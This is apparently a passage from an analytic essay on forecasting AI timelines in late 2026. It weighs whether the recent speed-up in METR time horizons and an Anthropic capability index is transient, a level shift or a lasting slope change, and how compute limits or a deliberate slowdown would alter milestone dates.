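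Mowshowitz thought the revision was overdue but that some people had taken it too far. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 in September, so anyone who believed the company could have known much of the news by then. But Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that people were treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

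Naam thinks such forecasts start from the wrong numbers. Estimates based on the index put the length of tasks AI can do at 33 times the length it completes with 80% reliability inside OpenAI, and 41 times the length it does at Google. A constant gap would matter less, but Naam finds that this one is growing.

### Does AI capability behave like output?

The 2020 recovery is a guide to AI timelines only if AI capability behaves much like output, the breaks in its trend come from outside, and the old trend returns. US output was back on CBO's pre-pandemic projection by mid-2022, so a forecaster who kept the old trend did better than one who revised it. Applied to AI, the same reasoning would mean keeping the long-run trend and expecting the fast growth of the past year to fade.

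Economic output and the METR time horizon are similar in that both have stayed close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale for years at a time, and both depend on steady growth in inputs. In both cases, it is also hard to tell whether the latest departure from the line will last.

Output could recover quickly in 2020 because the lockdowns had left workers and equipment idle. AI capability has no obvious equivalent. A crisis delays new models without making existing ones worse, and afterwards there may be no idle capacity for catching up. A downward shock to AI progress would therefore look less like the fall and rebound of 2020 than like a level shift, in which progress resumes at its old rate but stays below the old trend line. After an upward shock, companies keep what they have learned, so there is little reason to expect a fall back to that line.

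The industry's AI trend can also change while each company's growth rate stays about the same. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* (Todd, 2026) shows this for revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the total was rising. The trend in the best AI capabilities can also speed up when a faster-improving company overtakes the leader, so a break in the industry's trend does not necessarily mean that research itself has changed.

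The biggest difference is that AI timelines depend much more on the growth rate than on the starting level, whereas people remember 2020 mainly for a fall in the level of output. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a METR time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one working month from there takes eight doublings, which is 4.8 years if the doubling time is 218 days and 2.4 years if it is half as long. The 39-minute estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 16 to move the date that far.

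### Where do the breaks come from?

The 2020 recession had an outside cause, but the 2008 crisis grew out of mortgage lending and debt within the economy. The clearest breaks in AI trends so far have also come from inside the field. AI researchers invented reasoning models, and AI probably caused much of the later acceleration at Anthropic. The source matters because an outside shock usually fades once its cause is gone, whereas progress that speeds up research can bring more progress.

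A standard economic model of research shows when that happens. Let A be the quality of AI algorithms, E the computing power used for experiments and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · (E^(1−α) · L^α)^λ

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, α is the importance of labour relative to computing power, and λ is the return on extra research effort. Suppose AI does the research, its labour grows in proportion to A, and computing power stays fixed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

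A^(αλ − β)

If αλ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If αλ is smaller, AI labour still helps, but progress slows as ideas get harder to find. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.3, an α of 0.5 makes growth 15% faster each time A doubles, while an α of 0.2 makes it 7% slower. Roodman's equation for world output has the same structure, and a positive exponent leads to an explosion there too.

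Kwa and colleagues predicted some of this in March 2025. They expected substantial automation of AI research once METR time horizons reached tens of hours, and METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview passed 16 hours in the spring of 2026. That May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report, partly for overlooking the possibility of research speeding up a lot before AI could fully automate it. A few months later, METR found signs of such a speed-up.

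There is also evidence that AI still lacks some of the skills that a self-sustaining acceleration would need. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test based on two unpublished papers. AI agents received each paper's main question, thousands of dollars of computing credit and six days to write their own paper. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half their budget unspent. The sample was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, the agents failed in how they chose and abandoned lines of research, which benchmarks with clear right answers hardly test.

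The acceleration METR measured could have happened without compounding. People still run Anthropic's research and use AI mainly as an assistant, and better assistants could double the pace once without doubling it again. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

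### Would the old trend return?

*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It had not appeared at Anthropic by October 2026, but the predicted period also includes 2027. Anthropic's index could also slow once the company has finished catching up.

Trends have not always recovered after a disruption. US output returned to its projected path after 2020 but not after 2008. A new growth rate can also last for years, as with the slower growth in supercomputer performance after 2008 and the faster growth in aircraft speed records after 1956.

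The three kinds of rupture imply very different timelines. Suppose Anthropic's index grew at 1.9 times its old rate over the past year, which puts it 0.9 years ahead of the old line. Suppose also that reaching a milestone from the present level would take five years at the old rate.

| What the index does next | Years until the milestone |
|---|---|
| Returns to its old line (transient shock) | 5.9 |
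| Grows at the old rate from its present level (level shift) | 5.0 |
| Keeps growing at 1.9 times the old rate (slope change) | 2.6 |
| Keeps speeding up, adding 0.9 of the old rate every year | 1.8 |

Returning to the old line would require almost a year without progress, or a longer period of slow progress, so someone who expects the boom to end probably expects the level shift. In that case, every milestone arrives about 11 months earlier than the old trend implied, and forecasts need only a modest revision, rather than the large one that the slope change would require.

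If the slope has changed, METR's statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives an estimate of 1.8 to 3.3 years. Even 3.3 years is well short of the five years estimated under a level shift. Knowing whether the new rate will last would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than measuring the past year more precisely. Past data cannot show whether it will last, and economists had the same problem with past output in 2009 and 2020.

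### Shocks from outside

AI progress could still suffer an outside shock. A financial crisis would probably act mostly through investment, by leaving companies with less money for computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a way to estimate the effect. Their model implies that

future growth in the METR time horizon = (past growth in the METR time horizon / past growth in computing power) · future growth in computing power

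with all growth rates in logarithmic terms. If a crisis halved the growth of computing power for two years, and the old growth then resumed, every later milestone would arrive one year late. If growth stayed at half its old rate, the delay would keep increasing.

Whitfill and colleagues derived this rule from two observations, that computing power and the METR time horizon had both grown at constant rates. They assumed that computing power, not research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. As a check, they compared large and small models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The time horizon rose with training compute in nearly the same way across the models and benchmarks, and a single shared slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models, which they thought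 might come from how developers trained those models.

They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. A simple trend reaches a METR time horizon of one month in 2029, but the slowdown delays it to 2033. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than it would on the simple trend. The slowdown delays harder milestones more because less of the progress towards them happens before it starts.

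The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't fit this model easily, because progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. The model could still hold, because it also counts spending on experiments, which may have risen faster. But Whitfill and colleagues say it applies only while AI can't drive software progress without more computing power, and the November forecasts differ on whether it can.

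A deliberate slowdown is the shock that forecasters have discussed most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

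The group's August dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so neither set is an overall forecast of what will happen. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no such slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should give an overall chance of 45%.

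Other timelines leave out different things. METR's original trend line includes no shocks, although Kwa and colleagues separately discuss the automation of research and limits on computing power. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that lets users enter any future path of computing power, so they can model a financial crisis or an agreed cap, but not AI research that speeds itself up. None of these forecasts combines self-accelerating research, slower growth in computing power and a political slowdown, though one could easily cause another. For example, rapid acceleration is one of the main reasons people give for slowing down.

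### Forecasting during a break

Forecast corrections that gave recent data more weight worked well after lasting breaks but backfired after brief shocks. For AI in late 2026, this favours putting substantial probability on the faster growth rate and some on a return to the old one. Castle and colleagues usually waited for a second large miss before fitting a new trend. With AI, waiting three months for another set of scores does little harm if progress is close to its old pace, but a good deal if the speedup is doubling over roughly the same period.

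Using several curves helps only if they could fail for different reasons. Epoch AI compared eight curves, which guards against relying on a single shape. The AI Futures Project's three methods gave less protection in August because they all relied on one model. A more useful set would include a curve driven by computing power, one in which AI speeds up research and one in which growth falls back, and would state the odds of each.

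The same episode shows that intervals most need widening for near-term quantities. Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder was already wide, running from June 2027 to October 2070, but the August model was overconfident about the size of the speedup three months later. Forecasts of such intermediate quantities are worth publishing because they can be proved wrong soon enough to be useful.

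*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends deciding in advance what evidence would change a forecast. Two of its examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. It also recommends tracking several indicators in real time to catch sudden breaks, since annual reviews could come too late. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets a condition of this kind, promising to shorten timelines substantially if AI turns out to help researchers much more than expected.

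Such conditions should cover evidence against the trend as well as evidence for it. For instance, a forecaster could commit now to treating the past year as a level shift if Anthropic's index grows at less than 1.3 times its old rate up to October 2027, and as the start of a compounding acceleration if it grows at more than 2.8 times that rate. Anything in between would favour a lasting slope change. The forecaster would also need to fix the set of benchmarks and specify whether unreleased models count, since adding them raised the last estimate from 1.7 to 1.9.
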